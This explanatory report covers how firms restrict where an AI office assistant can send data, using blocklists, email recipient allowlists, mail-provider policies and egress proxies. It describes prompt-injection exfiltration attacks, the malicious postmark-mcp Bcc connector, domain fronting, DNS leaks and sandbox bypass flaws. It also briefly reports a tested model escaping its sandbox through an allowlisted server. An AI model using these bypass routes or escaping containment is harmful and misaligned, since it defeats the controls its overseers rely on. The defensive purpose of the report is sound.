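Blocklist operators could list hosts sooner if they accepted more wrong entries. *PhishTime* notes that they must keep these very rare to avoid disrupting legitimate sites, which is part of why detection is hard.

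Hacked websites make this worse. If an attacker hides a phishing page on a bakery's site, the blocklist operator can list that page's full address without listing the bakery's home page. The attacker can then put another page in a new folder. When *PhishTime* reused domains that already had pages listed, the blocklists caught only 4.3% of the new pages immediately. An egress proxy that sees only host names can't apply an entry for a single page, so it has to block the bakery's whole site or let the phishing page through.

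Blocking by IP address is even blunter, because many unrelated sites can share one address. Li and colleagues listed addresses that would cause serious disruption if a firm blocked them. Of the 47 feeds, 21 contained addresses belonging to some of the world's most popular websites. One malware feed contained 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, companies that serve web pages for hundreds of thousands of customers from shared machines. Such an entry may be correct, since an attacker may well have used the address, but a firm that blocks it loses access to everything else at that address.

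Wrong entries also take up staff time. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used commercial feeds, and one head of a security team said a paid source had "a negative value for us" because its alarms were mostly false. Buyers preferred small, carefully selected feeds that did not waste their analysts' time, and worried much less about what those feeds left out. This preference is understandable for a team that has to investigate every alarm, but it gives vendors more reason to remove doubtful entries than to find the missing ones that a firm needs if it relies on the feed to stop exfiltration.

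Old entries accumulate when nobody reviews a list. One public list that Kührer and colleagues followed had 127,745 domains at the end of the study, and its maintainers had removed only 281 in more than two years. Of the listed domains, 72.3% no longer had an owner. Such an entry does no harm until somebody registers the domain for an honest business. The business's emails and web requests then fail, and neither side can see why.

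Removing entries early is also risky, because an attacker can return to a domain once it is off the list. Operators disagree on how long to keep entries. Among the feeds that Li and colleagues examined, one kept each address for 90 days and another for 30, while most entries in a third lasted less than six days. Some feeds list only new discoveries and give no expiry dates, so subscribers have to decide how long to keep each entry.

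### What carries over to agents?

The phishing measurements apply best to an attack that reaches many agents. If an attacker plants injected text on a popular website and hundreds of firms' agents send data to the same server, someone is likely to notice and report it. A blocklist can then protect the agents that visit later. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, more than a third of victims reached the phishing page after it was in a feed, so even a late entry could still protect people.

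The contract email is different, because the attacker wrote it for one firm. If the agent obeys, it sends the contract within seconds, so a blocklist entry added 56 minutes later is too late to stop the leak. There may never be an entry, because the firm may not notice the leak and so would not report it.

Reporting a server that collects data from agents might not help much either. A browser blocklist's crawler visits a suspected page to see whether it imitates a bank or asks for a password, but this kind of server can accept data and return a blank page. That gives the crawler as little evidence as the hidden pages in *PhishTime* that Google never listed. No one appears to have measured how well blocklists cover these servers, but there is little reason to expect better coverage than for phishing pages, which have to display something to their victims.

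A browser applies its blocklist only to pages opened in that browser. To cover an agent's other connections, a firm has to load a suitable blocklist feed into the egress proxy.

With email, the attacker can also ask for the contract to be sent to a free mailbox at a large provider such as Gmail. The provider's domain will not appear on a list of phishing or disposable mail domains, and it may be decades old. Blocking the whole domain would stop the assistant from writing to customers and small suppliers who use the same provider. Blocking only the attacker's address would not help for long, since the attacker can open another account. To let the assistant write only to honest users of that provider, the firm has to allowlist their addresses one by one.

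## How is an allowlist of email recipients built and maintained?

An email can list recipients in several places, so an allowlist works only if the software checks every address that will receive the message against it.

### The check, step by step

An email's headers include the From, To and Cc lines that a reader sees. Its envelope is a separate list of addresses that the sending program gives to the mail server. The server delivers the message to the recipients on that list, whether or not the headers show them. A Bcc recipient is on the envelope but not in the headers that everyone else receives.

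Nylas, a company that sells an email API to developers, publishes a recipient check for AI agents. The code collects the To, Cc and Bcc addresses, strips stray spaces, converts them to lower case, and takes whatever follows the last @ as the domain. If any domain is missing from the allowlist, the code raises an error and doesn't send the message to anyone. The check sits in a wrapper function that is the agent's only way to send email. A complete check also has to handle group addresses, since one address can stand for many people.

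Suppose the author of the contract email becomes more careful. The new version asks the office assistant to send the signed contract to the supplier's real contact, copy in the firm's sales team, and add a blind copy for an "archive". The assistant calls its email tool with three recipients:

- To: Lena Ortiz <Lena.Ortiz@Supplier.example>
- Cc: sales@firm.example
- Bcc: archive@contract-store.example

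The wrapper then works through five steps:

1. It collects all three addresses. If it read only the To field, it would find an ordinary supplier and let the message go.
2. It normalises them, which here means dropping the display name "Lena Ortiz" and changing capitals to lower case.
3. It looks up the sales group in the firm's directory and replaces it with its five members, four employees and a freelancer who uses a personal mailbox.
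4. It compares the resulting seven addresses with the allowlist. Lena and the four employees pass. The freelancer and the archive fail.
5. It refuses the whole message, logs the two failing addresses and shows them to the user.

The firm can then decide whether the freelancer belongs on the allowlist or should leave the group. Nobody at the firm has heard of the archive.

Refusing to send the message at all alerts the user that something is wrong, and the user may trace the problem to the injected email. Sending it to everyone except the two failing addresses would also have kept the contract from the thief, but partial delivery can spread a bad address. If the address was in Cc, the other recipients still see it there, and anyone who replies to all will write to the thief.

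Developers can easily leave a recipient field out of the allowlist check. A Nylas recipe on prompt injection tells them to reject every To, Cc and Bcc address that isn't on the list, but its sample code checks only the To addresses. An agent built from that sample would send a blind copy to an address that isn't on the list.

Code that searches the recipient field as plain text can approve the wrong address. A sender can put anything in a display name, including an address, so "ana@firm.example" <thief@attacker.example> contains a permitted address but is delivered to thief@attacker.example. Searching for part of a domain is just as unsafe, because "supplier.example" also appears in "supplier.example.attacker.example". The code should extract the actual address and compare its full domain with the allowlist. It should then give the mail server the cleaned address it checked, because the server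 might read the original text differently.

An exact comparison rejects near-miss domains like the ones that Baek and colleagues' agents guessed, as well as domains that swap a Latin letter for an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Lookalikes are more dangerous when a person checks a domain by eye before adding it to the allowlist.

### When one permitted recipient clears the rest

Nylas also lets its customers write rules that run on its own servers before a message goes to the mail provider. These rules cover To, Cc, Bcc and any other envelope recipient, and a blocking rule stops the whole send. They work well for refusing particular recipients, but an allowlist is harder to express. Muhammad explains in *Allowlists and Blocklists for Agent Mailboxes* that the rules have an operator for "in this list" but none for "not in this list". He therefore builds an allowlist for incoming mail by writing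 an "is_not" condition for each trusted domain and joining the conditions with "all". The rule then blocks any message whose sender is outside those domains.

That works for incoming mail because each message has one sender. An outgoing message can have many recipients, and Nylas defines "is_not" as true only when no recipient matches the value. A sample outbound allowlist by Barraclough, in *Agent Rules and Policies*, a Nylas guide, permits the domains trusted.com and internal.org and joins the two conditions with "any". Under the documented definition, neither "any" nor "all" produces an allowlist:

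| Recipients of the message | Conditions joined with "any" | Conditions joined with "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at trusted.com | blocked | sent |
| A thief | blocked | blocked |
| Someone at trusted.com and a thief | blocked | sent |
| Someone at each permitted domain and a thief | sent | sent |

If the rule uses "any", it blocks ordinary mail to a single permitted domain. Using "all" lets that mail through, but it also lets through a message addressed to both a permitted recipient and the thief. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the allowlist in the wrapper, where code checks each recipient separately.

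A similar mistake is possible in Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365. An administrator can write a rule that rejects mail from the assistant to anyone outside the firm, with an exception for listed domains. Microsoft's *Mail flow rule conditions and exceptions (predicates) in Exchange Online* distinguishes ordinary recipient exceptions from "any recipient" exceptions. With an ordinary exception, Exchange would deliver the contract to Lena and reject the archive's copy. With an "any recipient" exception, Lena's address would exempt the whole message, and the archive would get its copy.

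The consultant Paul Cunningham described the usual allowlist rule for an older version of Exchange. He reported that when a message was addressed to both permitted and unpermitted recipients, only the permitted ones received it. Some readers commented that on their servers, including one permitted recipient was enough for the message to reach everyone. An administrator can check which happens on their own server by sending the same harmless test message to one listed and one unlisted address together.

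### Mail that the check never receives

Some messages reach people whose individual addresses don't appear in the email tool, and the simplest case is a message to a group. Exchange replaces a group with its members before it applies the rules, so it checks each person, but a check in the email tool has to look up the members itself. It can't do this for a mailing list that another company runs, so the firm should treat such a list as an outside recipient with unknown readers and usually leave it off the allowlist.

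Google's *Restrict email messages to authorized addresses or domains only* describes a Google Workspace setting that lets chosen users exchange email only with listed addresses or domains. Google warns that people who can post to Google Groups may be able to bypass it.

The allowlist check happens before any forwarding. A colleague on the allowlist may have a mailbox rule that forwards everything to a private account, so a contract the agent sends there would leave the firm. An agent that can change mailbox settings could also create its own forwarding rule, and new mail would then leave without another call to the email tool. An Exchange rule that matches mail from the assistant may miss this forwarded mail because, as Microsoft notes, it keeps the original sender's address.

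The firm can deny the agent access to those settings and turn off automatic forwarding to outsiders. It can allow exceptions where some forwarding is necessary. An administrator's forum post, *Policy for limiting external domains and allowing particular external receivers* (spetrova1, 2025), describes a rule that rejects forwarded mail unless the recipient's domain is on a short list.

Calendar and file-sharing services also send email. If the assistant creates a meeting and adds a guest, the calendar service can email that guest the title, description and list of attendees. Sharing a document gives the recipient the document as well as a message. According to MXGuardian's *Configure Google Workspace Outbound Filtering Using a Content Compliance Rule*, Google may send the notice of a shared Drive file from a google.com address. MXGuardian, which filters outgoing mail, would refuse to relay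 such a message because google.com isn't one of the customer's domains, so it advises customers to let Google deliver these notices directly, bypassing the filter. The office firm should therefore check the calendar tool's guest field and the file tool's "share with" field against the same allowlist it uses for email.

### Why the last check belongs at the mail provider

A check in front of the email tool works only if the tool sends what the agent asked it to send. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a connector developers used to send email through the commercial mail service Postmark, did not do this. The connector was built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI assistants access to outside tools.

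The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. It contained one extra line of code, which added an address at giftshop.club to the Bcc field of every message. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) quotes Koi's co-founder as saying that the copied mail included password resets, invoices and internal memos. Postmark said that an impostor had published the package and that its real API was unaffected.

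Koi estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It guessed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails daily. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm, the public library that hosted it. Downloads can include repeat installations and users who never updated to the bad version, so the number of victims is uncertain. Removing the package from npm did not remove the copies people had already installed.

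The office firm's wrapper would not have caught this, because the connector would have added the Bcc after the wrapper had approved the assistant's request to write to a customer on the allowlist. An egress proxy would also have permitted the connection, because the connector was contacting Postmark as usual. The assistant would have received a report that the send had succeeded.

A mail provider can check the recipients of the finished message. AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES* includes a sample policy for Amazon's email service, SES, that lets a program send only if every To, Cc and Bcc address ends in "@example.com". If a connector that secretly added a Bcc had used an account with such a policy, SES would have refused its messages, and the firm would probably have noticed on the first day.

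The policy is case sensitive, so it would block an address ending in "@Example.com", which is inconvenient but leaks no data. It also covers only two of the service's functions for sending mail, so the firm should not let the connector use the others.

The provider's check can't fully replace the wrapper, because the provider may not have access to the firm's customer records or the conversation that led to the message. Nylas recommends enforcing rules in both places. The provider's check also wouldn't catch a connector that posted a copy of each message directly to a web server run by the connector's author. To block that, the firm needs a list of permitted hosts at the egress proxy.

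Microsoft's controls can also restrict an agent's mail separately from everyone else's. Power Automate and Power Apps are Microsoft's tools for building automated workflows. Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* explains that messages sent through the Outlook connector in these tools carry a header naming the application. An administrator can reject all such outbound mail and then exempt particular workflows by their identifiers. If the office firm's assistant were built with these tools, the firm could restrict the assistant's mail while employees continued to write to anyone from Outlook.

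### How specific should an entry be?

In the strictest setup, the model doesn't choose the recipient. Cloudflare's *Configure send bindings* shows how a developer can restrict a program to sending email to one address, so that a reporting agent, for example, can email only its owner. Maester's *MT.1116* is an automated security test, rated "High" severity, for Microsoft Copilot Studio agents that can send email when AI-generated content can influence the recipient, subject or body. Maester's advice is nearly as strict as Cloudflare's single-address setup. It recommends removing the email tool from agents that don't need it and giving the rest a fixed list of recipients.

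The office assistant writes to many people, so its allowlist has to leave the model some choice. Listing exact addresses leaves it the least. Nylas estimates that most internal agents write to fewer than 20 addresses, which one person can review in a few minutes. Exact addresses are also the only safe entries for customers who use Gmail or another large provider.

A domain entry saves work when a customer has many employees, but it permits every address at that domain. If the assistant gets a name wrong, the message may reach a stranger in another department. Exchange also applies a domain entry to all subdomains, while the Nylas sample code matches only the exact domain. A university or large company may let outside groups run subdomains, so an entry that covers subdomains could also allow email to those groups.

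The company directory is a better source for colleagues' addresses than a domain entry, because it contains only people who exist. New employees appear in it and leavers drop out without anyone editing the allowlist. The directory may also hold guests and outside contacts, whom the firm should exclude.

AgentMail's *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* suggests loading every existing customer's address into an agent's send allowlist. AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents, applies that list to replies, forwards and drafts as well as new messages. This suits the office firm, except that its assistant updates the customer database. A prompt injection in an email could make the assistant record the attacker as a new customer, and the next import would add the attacker's address to the allowlist. The firm should import addresses only from a field that the assistant can't edit,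 or have a person approve each new address before it reaches the allowlist.

### The attacker can be part of the thread

When an agent answers an email, the other people in the conversation may seem like a natural allowlist, and Nylas calls them the safest source of recipients for a reply. The wrapper fetches the original message and allows the agent to send only to its From and Reply-To addresses. If the email contains an instruction to send something to a new address, the wrapper blocks it.

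But the attacker wrote the contract email, so the attacker's address is in the From line. With a small change to the text, the attacker could ask the assistant to reply with the contract attached instead of forwarding it to an archive, and the wrapper would permit the reply. The attacker could also forge the supplier's address in From and put their own in Reply-To, which lets a sender direct replies to a different address.

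The office firm can also require each participant to be on its general allowlist. This would allow Lena but block the attacker, whichever header held the attacker's address. The firm could also count an address as known if an employee has written to it before. Messages that the assistant sent on its own should not count, because an attacker who tricked it into sending one email would then become a known contact.

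Restricting an agent to replies doesn't necessarily limit who receives its email. Nylas can block everything except replies, but it identifies a reply from the request or from headers that link one message to another, without checking the recipients. An agent could answer a customer's email and add a stranger in Bcc, and the message would still count as a reply.

### Adding and removing entries

A firm can build its first allowlist from the mail its employees have sent. Received mail is a poor source of permitted recipients because anyone can get into it by writing to the firm. Muhammad suggests exporting the sender domains from a month of incoming mail, which is reasonable for deciding whose mail an agent should read. Nylas recommends at least 14 days of dry runs, in which the agent composes messages and the wrapper records the recipients without sending them. A person then reviews the recipients.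 The review can uncover missing entries, and it catches messages to the wrong person at a permitted domain, which a domain list would let through.

An administrator should make any later changes to the list. In Google Workspace, only someone with the required administrator privilege can edit the list of permitted correspondents, and Google logs each change. The agent must not be able to add entries, because whoever controls its instructions could then control the list. Nylas' *Agent Account Rules and Lists API Cookbook* accordingly tells developers to keep rule definitions and list identifiers in the application's configuration and out of the model's output.

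The agent must also have no other way to edit the list. In Nylas's examples, the same type of API key authorizes both sending mail and changing lists. If the agent could run commands and read that key, it could approve its own recipients. The firm should keep the key in a separate service that accepts only requests to send mail.

The assistant may still ask for an addition. If a new customer writes in and the wrapper blocks the assistant's reply, the assistant can put the address in a queue with the reason for the request, and an employee who knows the account can decide. The employee should see the full address, with any non-Latin letters marked, and confirm it through a phone number or contact the firm already had. Replying to the email that supplied the address wouldn't verify it, because an attacker who sent that email could simply confirm the address. The queue has to stay short enough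 for employees to read each request.

Each entry for an outside recipient should have an owner and an expiry date, such as the end of a supplier's contract. On that date, the owner renews the entry or lets it lapse. Otherwise, an entry for a former supplier can stay on the list after the supplier no longer controls the domain.

People also change jobs, and their contacts keep using the old addresses. In a comment on Cunningham's article, an administrator described a vendor's representative who had moved to another company. He had asked his colleagues to use her new address, but many kept writing to the old one. An exact entry for the old address would have let an assistant make the same mistake, and the mail might have gone to her successor or a shared inbox at her former employer.

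If the office firm learns that a contact has left, it should remove the old entry at once and treat the new address as a new recipient. The contact may now work for a competitor. A message announcing a change of address is also a common way to start a fraud, so the firm should confirm the change before approving the new address.

Deleting the last entry from an AgentMail allowlist would let the agent write to anyone, because the list takes effect only once it has an entry. In the Nylas sample code, by contrast, an empty allowlist blocks every recipient. Google's changes may take up to 24 hours to apply. After any edit, the firm can send test messages to one address that should be allowed and one that should be blocked.

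A list can also be temporarily unavailable. If a technical fault prevents Nylas from evaluating a blocking rule, it refuses the message and returns a retryable error. The office assistant's software should try again later and not switch to a mail account that lacks the rule.

### Recipients that nobody can list in advance

Nylas acknowledges that a static allowlist will get in the way of support agents, which must answer people writing for the first time, and sales agents, which must contact strangers. For a sales tool, it suggests dropping the domain check and relying on a volume cap, human approval and a search for unusual recipients. A cap such as its recommended 50 messages an hour limits the damage from an agent stuck in a loop, but an attacker can steal a contract with one message. When a user starts the task, the permitted recipients can instead be derived from that user's request.

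The safest option is to let the agent write drafts but give it no tool for sending. A person reads each draft, checks the recipients and sends it. Nylas estimates that 80% of useful email work, such as sorting, summarising and drafting, can be done without sending anything. That share will vary between jobs, but the office assistant could do most of its work this way. A busy support desk may not have the staff to read every draft.

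A support agent can instead send replies on its own if it has little to leak. The wrapper sets the recipient from the customer's incoming message, and the agent can read only public help pages and that customer's records. An attacker who writes in gets a reply, but the agent can't leak anyone else's contract because it can't read it. The firm has to identify the customer by a login or a verified email domain, since a name or an order number in the message proves little.

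For sales agents and routine notices, the firm can write the email text in advance. The model picks a template, and ordinary code fills in a few values, such as a name and an appointment time. The recipient can be anyone, because the template has no field that could hold a confidential document such as a contract. This protection weakens if the firm adds a free-text field, an attachment or a link that the model writes, because each can carry private data.

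A middle option is to require approval for new recipients. The agent can write freely to people on the allowlist, but an employee must approve the first message to anyone else. If the employee approves only that message, the wrapper should send exactly the text and attachments the employee saw and should not add the recipient to the allowlist. Otherwise, an attacker could ask a harmless question, get the answer approved, and ask for the contract in the next email.

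## How is an allowlist of API endpoints built, enforced and maintained?

The office assistant sends every email through one tool, so the firm can check recipients there. Web requests don't all pass through one tool, so the firm puts its list of allowed hosts in an egress proxy and blocks every other route out of the sandbox.

### One request through the proxy

Suppose the assistant writes a short script to update a customer's phone number. The customer database's API is at crm.example, one of the 12 hosts on the firm's allowlist.

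The script runs in a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. In Claude Code on Linux, for example, the operating system isolates the script and a relay program carries its traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. If the script tries to reach a server without going through the proxy, the connection fails.

The API uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, so the script first sends the proxy a request to open a tunnel to crm.example. The proxy can read this request. It extracts the host name, converts it to a standard form (lower case, without a final dot) and checks it against the list. crm.example is on the list, so the proxy looks up its IP address, connects, and relays data in both directions. The script and the database then set up encryption keys through the tunnel, after which the proxy can't read the data it relays.

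If an email with injected instructions leads the assistant to write a script that contacts drop.attacker.example, the proxy finds no allowlist entry for that host, returns an error and logs the attempt. It never connects to the attacker's server, so no part of the contract leaves.

Other kinds of traffic need their own rules. Docker's *Policies* describes sandboxes that can reach the outside only through a proxy on the user's machine. A user can allow another kind of connection, such as a remote login over SSH, by adding a rule for a specific IP address and port. Docker blocks the UDP and ICMP protocols, which can also carry data, and no rule can unblock them.

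### What the proxy can and cannot see

Encryption hides a request's path, method, headers and body from the proxy. The proxy sees the host name, the address it connects to, and the time and amount of traffic, so it can't tell whether the script is updating one phone number or uploading the whole contract to a different function of the same API.

The program in the sandbox also supplies the host name that the proxy checks, and that name may be false. Many websites share servers, so a program can request a listed site through the proxy, then request a different site on the same server once encryption has started. Anthropic warns that this technique, called domain fronting, could bypass Claude Code's built-in proxy, which doesn't decrypt traffic.

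A firm that needs finer rules can use a proxy that decrypts requests. The firm creates its own certificate authority, which issues the certificates that prove a server's identity, and makes the sandbox trust it. The proxy then answers the script as though it were crm.example, decrypts the request and checks it. If the request passes, the proxy sends it to the real crm.example over a second encrypted connection.

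| Rule | Example | What the proxy must read |
|---|---|---|
| Host | crm.example | The request to open a tunnel |
| Path | Only addresses under /contacts/ | The decrypted URL |
| Method | Only GET, which asks for data | The decrypted request |
| Account | Only the firm's own API key | The decrypted headers or body |

Path rules suit a host that offers many functions when the agent needs only one. GitHub accepts whole URLs as allowlist entries in the settings of its Copilot coding agent. An entry for packages.contoso.corp/project-1/ permits everything under that path but not /project-2.

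Rules on HTTP methods can stop an agent from posting a file or changing a record. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how users of Codex, the company's coding agent, can restrict cloud tasks to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for reading. In an example on the same page, a bug report contains an injected command that posts the project's latest change to an outside server. The restriction would block that command but not a GET request with a password written into the URL, so it can't replace the host list. The restriction can also break harmless work, because some APIs use POST for searches.

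An account rule checks whose API key a request uses. Anthropic added such a check to its Cowork product after files were sent out through a permitted API with an attacker's key. A proxy decrypts each request and passes it on only if it contains the session's own token. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork requests from those of other API customers.

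The proxy can also add keys to requests, such as the key to the customer database, so that the agent never holds them and can't send them to anyone. Docker supports this for requests that go through its ordinary proxy.

A proxy that decrypts traffic handles passwords and customer data in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. Some programs also reject the proxy's substitute certificate. When a program won't work behind the proxy, someone will be tempted to let it bypass the proxy, and the host list will then no longer cover it.

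The office firm could avoid much of this by giving the assistant a narrow tool instead of general access to the API. The tool runs outside the sandbox, accepts a customer number and a phone number, builds the URL itself and adds the key. The sandbox's allowlist then doesn't have to include crm.example. The tool must still check that the customer number is a number, since text such as "../export" could change the URL's path.

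### Redirects, wildcard entries and name lookup

A server can answer a request with a redirect, an instruction to fetch a different URL. If crm.example redirects the script to files.attacker.example, the script has to request a new connection through the proxy, which blocks it. Docker applies its rules to every outbound request, including those that follow a redirect.

Redirects can bypass the allowlist when a tool fetches pages from outside the sandbox. A developer may check the URL the model supplied but then fetch it with a library that follows redirects automatically, so only the first host gets checked. The tool should either refuse redirects or check each new URL before following it.

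A wildcard entry saves typing, but its meaning varies by product. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the rules for the version of Codex that runs on a user's own machine.

| Entry | Docker | Codex on a user's machine | GitHub Copilot's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | That host only | That host only | That host and all subdomains |
| *.example.com | Subdomains only | Subdomains only | Not needed |
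| **.example.com | Not documented for single domains | That host and all subdomains | Not needed |

An administrator who copies a Docker list into Copilot's settings would therefore permit every subdomain of every entry, even though the text of the list is the same. This matters most on services that give each customer a subdomain, where one wildcard can let an agent send data to thousands of customers the administrator doesn't know.

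Programs in the sandbox can pass domain names to the proxy instead of looking them up themselves, so the firm can block all DNS lookups from the sandbox. This prevents a program from leaking data to an attacker's name server by including the data in a domain name it looks up.

When the proxy looks up a domain, whoever controls that domain chooses the numerical address it gets back, and can point it at a machine inside the firm. OpenAI's Codex refuses any host name that leads to a private address, even one on the allowlist, and any name whose lookup fails. An attacker could still give a public address when Codex checks and a private one a moment later when it connects. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and says that closing it would mean connecting only to the address that passed the check.

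Some firms skip the proxy and load the allowed IP addresses into a firewall. These addresses change, so the firewall must look them up again regularly, and one address may serve many unrelated sites. OpenAI publishes an example firewall for running Codex in a container, but calls it a starting point and tells users who rely on it to add protections against these problems.

### What the products allow by default

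According to their makers' 2026 documentation, agents differ widely in what they can reach before anyone edits a list, and in which of their tools the list applies to. The GitLab entry is from GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* and covers agents that work on GitLab's servers or a customer's own.

| Product | Network access by default | What the list covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user must switch the sandbox on; it then permits no host without approval | Shell commands and the programs they start |
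| Codex on a user's machine | Off; once on, unrestricted unless the user also enables the proxy | Shell commands and the programs they start |
| Codex cloud | Off while the agent works, open during setup | The agent's work, but not setup scripts |
| Docker sandboxes | The user chooses Open, Balanced or Locked Down at first start | All traffic leaving the sandbox |
| GitLab Duo remote flows | GitLab's own services and the local machine, if the sandbox can start | Everything in the sandboxed job |
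| GitHub Copilot's agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of software sources | Programs started from its shell tool |

In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of permitted hosts applies only to shell commands. The tool for fetching web pages and connectors built on MCP follow separate permission rules, so a connector like the malicious postmark-mcp could contact its author's server even if the sandbox permitted no hosts. Copilot's firewall also doesn't cover MCP servers, and GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

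In Codex, web search is separate from the network setting. By default, the search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't load live pages, so attackers can't collect data by getting it to open a page on their server. Users who give Codex full access to their machine get live search by default, which removes that protection.

Docker's coverage is the widest because the whole agent runs inside the sandbox. Docker also checks the policy before a program in the sandbox can open a page in the user's ordinary browser. But the strictest setting, Locked Down, blocks even the model provider, so the agent can't work until the user allows the provider's host.

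Codex users can easily leave an allowlist unenforced by mistake. If they write the list and turn on network access but forget to enable the proxy feature that applies the list, commands can connect anywhere. The opposite mistake, enabling the proxy but not network access, leaves the agent offline, which the user will notice.

The ready-made lists are broad because programmers install software from many places. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list for Codex cloud has about 70 domains, including google.com, microsoft.com and github.com. GitLab's recommended list has about 170 entries, including a wildcard for Amazon's file storage, where anyone can open an account. GitLab leaves this list off by default and warns that data could be sent out through its entries. GitHub turns its recommended list on by default, but an organisation can switch it off.

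Codex cloud reduces the need for such a list because its setup scripts install software with full internet access, and the agent then works offline. OpenAI also removes stored secrets before the agent starts, so an injected instruction that the agent reads afterwards can't steal them. A malicious package could still steal a secret during setup. The office assistant installs no software, so none of these ready-made lists suits it, and its list should start empty.

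### Starting from what the agent needs

OpenAI says that finding the right domains can take trial and error. A firm can do this with dummy data by running its assistant on ordinary tasks with every host blocked, checking which requests fail, allowing the hosts the work requires, and running the tasks again.

Several products show the firm which hosts its agents tried to reach. Docker logs each allowed or blocked host with a count and the time of the last request. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, an operator sees the blocked host, the program that tried to reach it and, if available, the method and path, and can then approve or deny the request. When Copilot's request is blocked, GitHub posts a warning on the code change Copilot was working on, with the blocked address and the command responsible. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a separate tool for automated agent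 jobs, can be run as a trial to check which domains a job needs before it goes live. *Configurable network isolation and user notifications for Duo Agent platform* sets out GitLab's aim of letting Duo users see blocked attempts and adjust their lists.

A log records the hosts the agent tried to reach, some of which may be unnecessary or harmful. If the agent reads an injected email during the trial, the attacker's server will appear among the blocked hosts. Before approving a host, someone should find out who runs it, what the agent would send there, and whether a stranger could open an account there and receive data.

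The same questions apply to internal services. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) describes how a model being tested at OpenAI escaped its sandbox through a faulty package server on its allowlist.

Anthropic first thought of an allowlist entry as permission to talk to a destination, but came to regard it as a grant of every function available at that host. The firm should therefore limit what each entry permits. The entry for the customer database could record the host crm.example, the path /contacts/, the two methods the assistant uses and the firm's own API key. Like an entry for an email recipient, it should have an owner and an expiry date. It should also name the agent that needs it.

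The firm should keep a separate list for each agent, so that instructions injected through an email can't make another agent contact sites that only the supplier-research agent needs. Docker lets users attach a rule to a single sandbox, and its *Network policies* describes fixed rules that come with each kit, a ready-made sandbox setup. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows domain rules within a named profile that also sets which folders Codex may read and change. GitHub has separate settings for Copilot's coding agent and code reviewer.

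At each review, the firm can use the log to shorten the list. An entry with no traffic for three months is probably unnecessary, and if the firm removes one by mistake, it will find out when a request to that endpoint is blocked.

### The cost of asking

A firm could build the list gradually by asking the user whenever the agent needs a new host. Claude Code's history suggests that users would approve most requests. Its users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and Anthropic responded with the sandbox that cut prompts by 84%.

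Claude Code adds an approved host to the allowed list for future commands, so a careless approval can do lasting harm. If users approved new hosts at the 93% rate, 100 prompts would add 93 hosts to the list, but that rate covers every kind of prompt and may be different for hosts. Anthropic doesn't give an approval rate for the prompts that remained after it introduced the sandbox, so it isn't clear whether people read those more carefully.

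Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more. Interrupting works when someone can watch a task go wrong over several minutes, but uploading a contract may take only a second.

OpenAI's Codex can send blocked network requests to a second AI agent for review, which spares users some prompts. The reviewer checks for signs of exfiltration, and if the review fails to complete, Codex doesn't run the action. Each exception then depends on a model's judgment, which an attacker can try to influence. It is safer to approve the usual hosts in advance and have an administrator review the rest without time pressure.

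### Who can widen the list

An agent's settings often come from a combination of the company, the user and the project folder. If the software simply combines these settings, anyone who can edit one source can add a host to the agent's allowlist.

Claude Code normally combines lists in this way. An administrator can set it to accept allowed domains only from the company's configuration and block all others without asking. But developers can still list commands to run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic provides no setting to stop them from adding to that list. If a developer adds a file-transfer program, the domain allowlist no longer restricts where that program can send data.

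In GitLab's strict mode, project owners can forbid further hosts, but GitLab ignores any they try to permit. In the flexible mode, it merges their additions with the administrator's list. Since April 2026, GitHub has let organisation owners manage Copilot's firewall for all their repositories, according to *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Owners can stop individual repositories from adding their own entries, though repositories are allowed to by default. In Docker, a company's central rules replace a user's local rules unless the administrator delegates that kind of rule.

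An allowlist kept in the project folder can be reasonably safe if another person has to approve changes to it. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* relies on this approval, keeping the list in a file alongside the code, where GitLab's usual rules for protecting and approving code changes apply. But the agent may propose a new host the same way it proposes new code, so the reviewer has to notice one extra line in what may be a long change.

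Settings in a folder supplied by someone else are untrusted content. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let Claude Code act on such content before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, opening a stranger's project would have run the stranger's commands at startup. Anthropic now delays reading project settings until the user agrees to trust the folder. The sandbox also stops shell commands from changing Claude Code's own settings files.

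### When enforcement fails

A good allowlist gives no protection if the software applies it wrongly or not at all. In late 2025, Anthropic's sandbox software did not properly restrict the network when the list of allowed domains was empty, so the strictest possible list could leave the network open. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in its database of security flaws, rates the severity as low, at 2.3 out of 10, though the flaw seems more serious than that for a firm that had chosen to allow no domains.

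Anthropic released the fix on 26 November 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, the researcher Aonan Guan complained that the warning named only an underlying software library, which most Claude Code users had never heard of. These users therefore had no notice that their sandbox might have been open for over a month. Guan also found a second flaw, which let a specially written host name pass the check while the connection went to a different host. Anthropic said it had already found that flaw itself and fixed it in March 2026.

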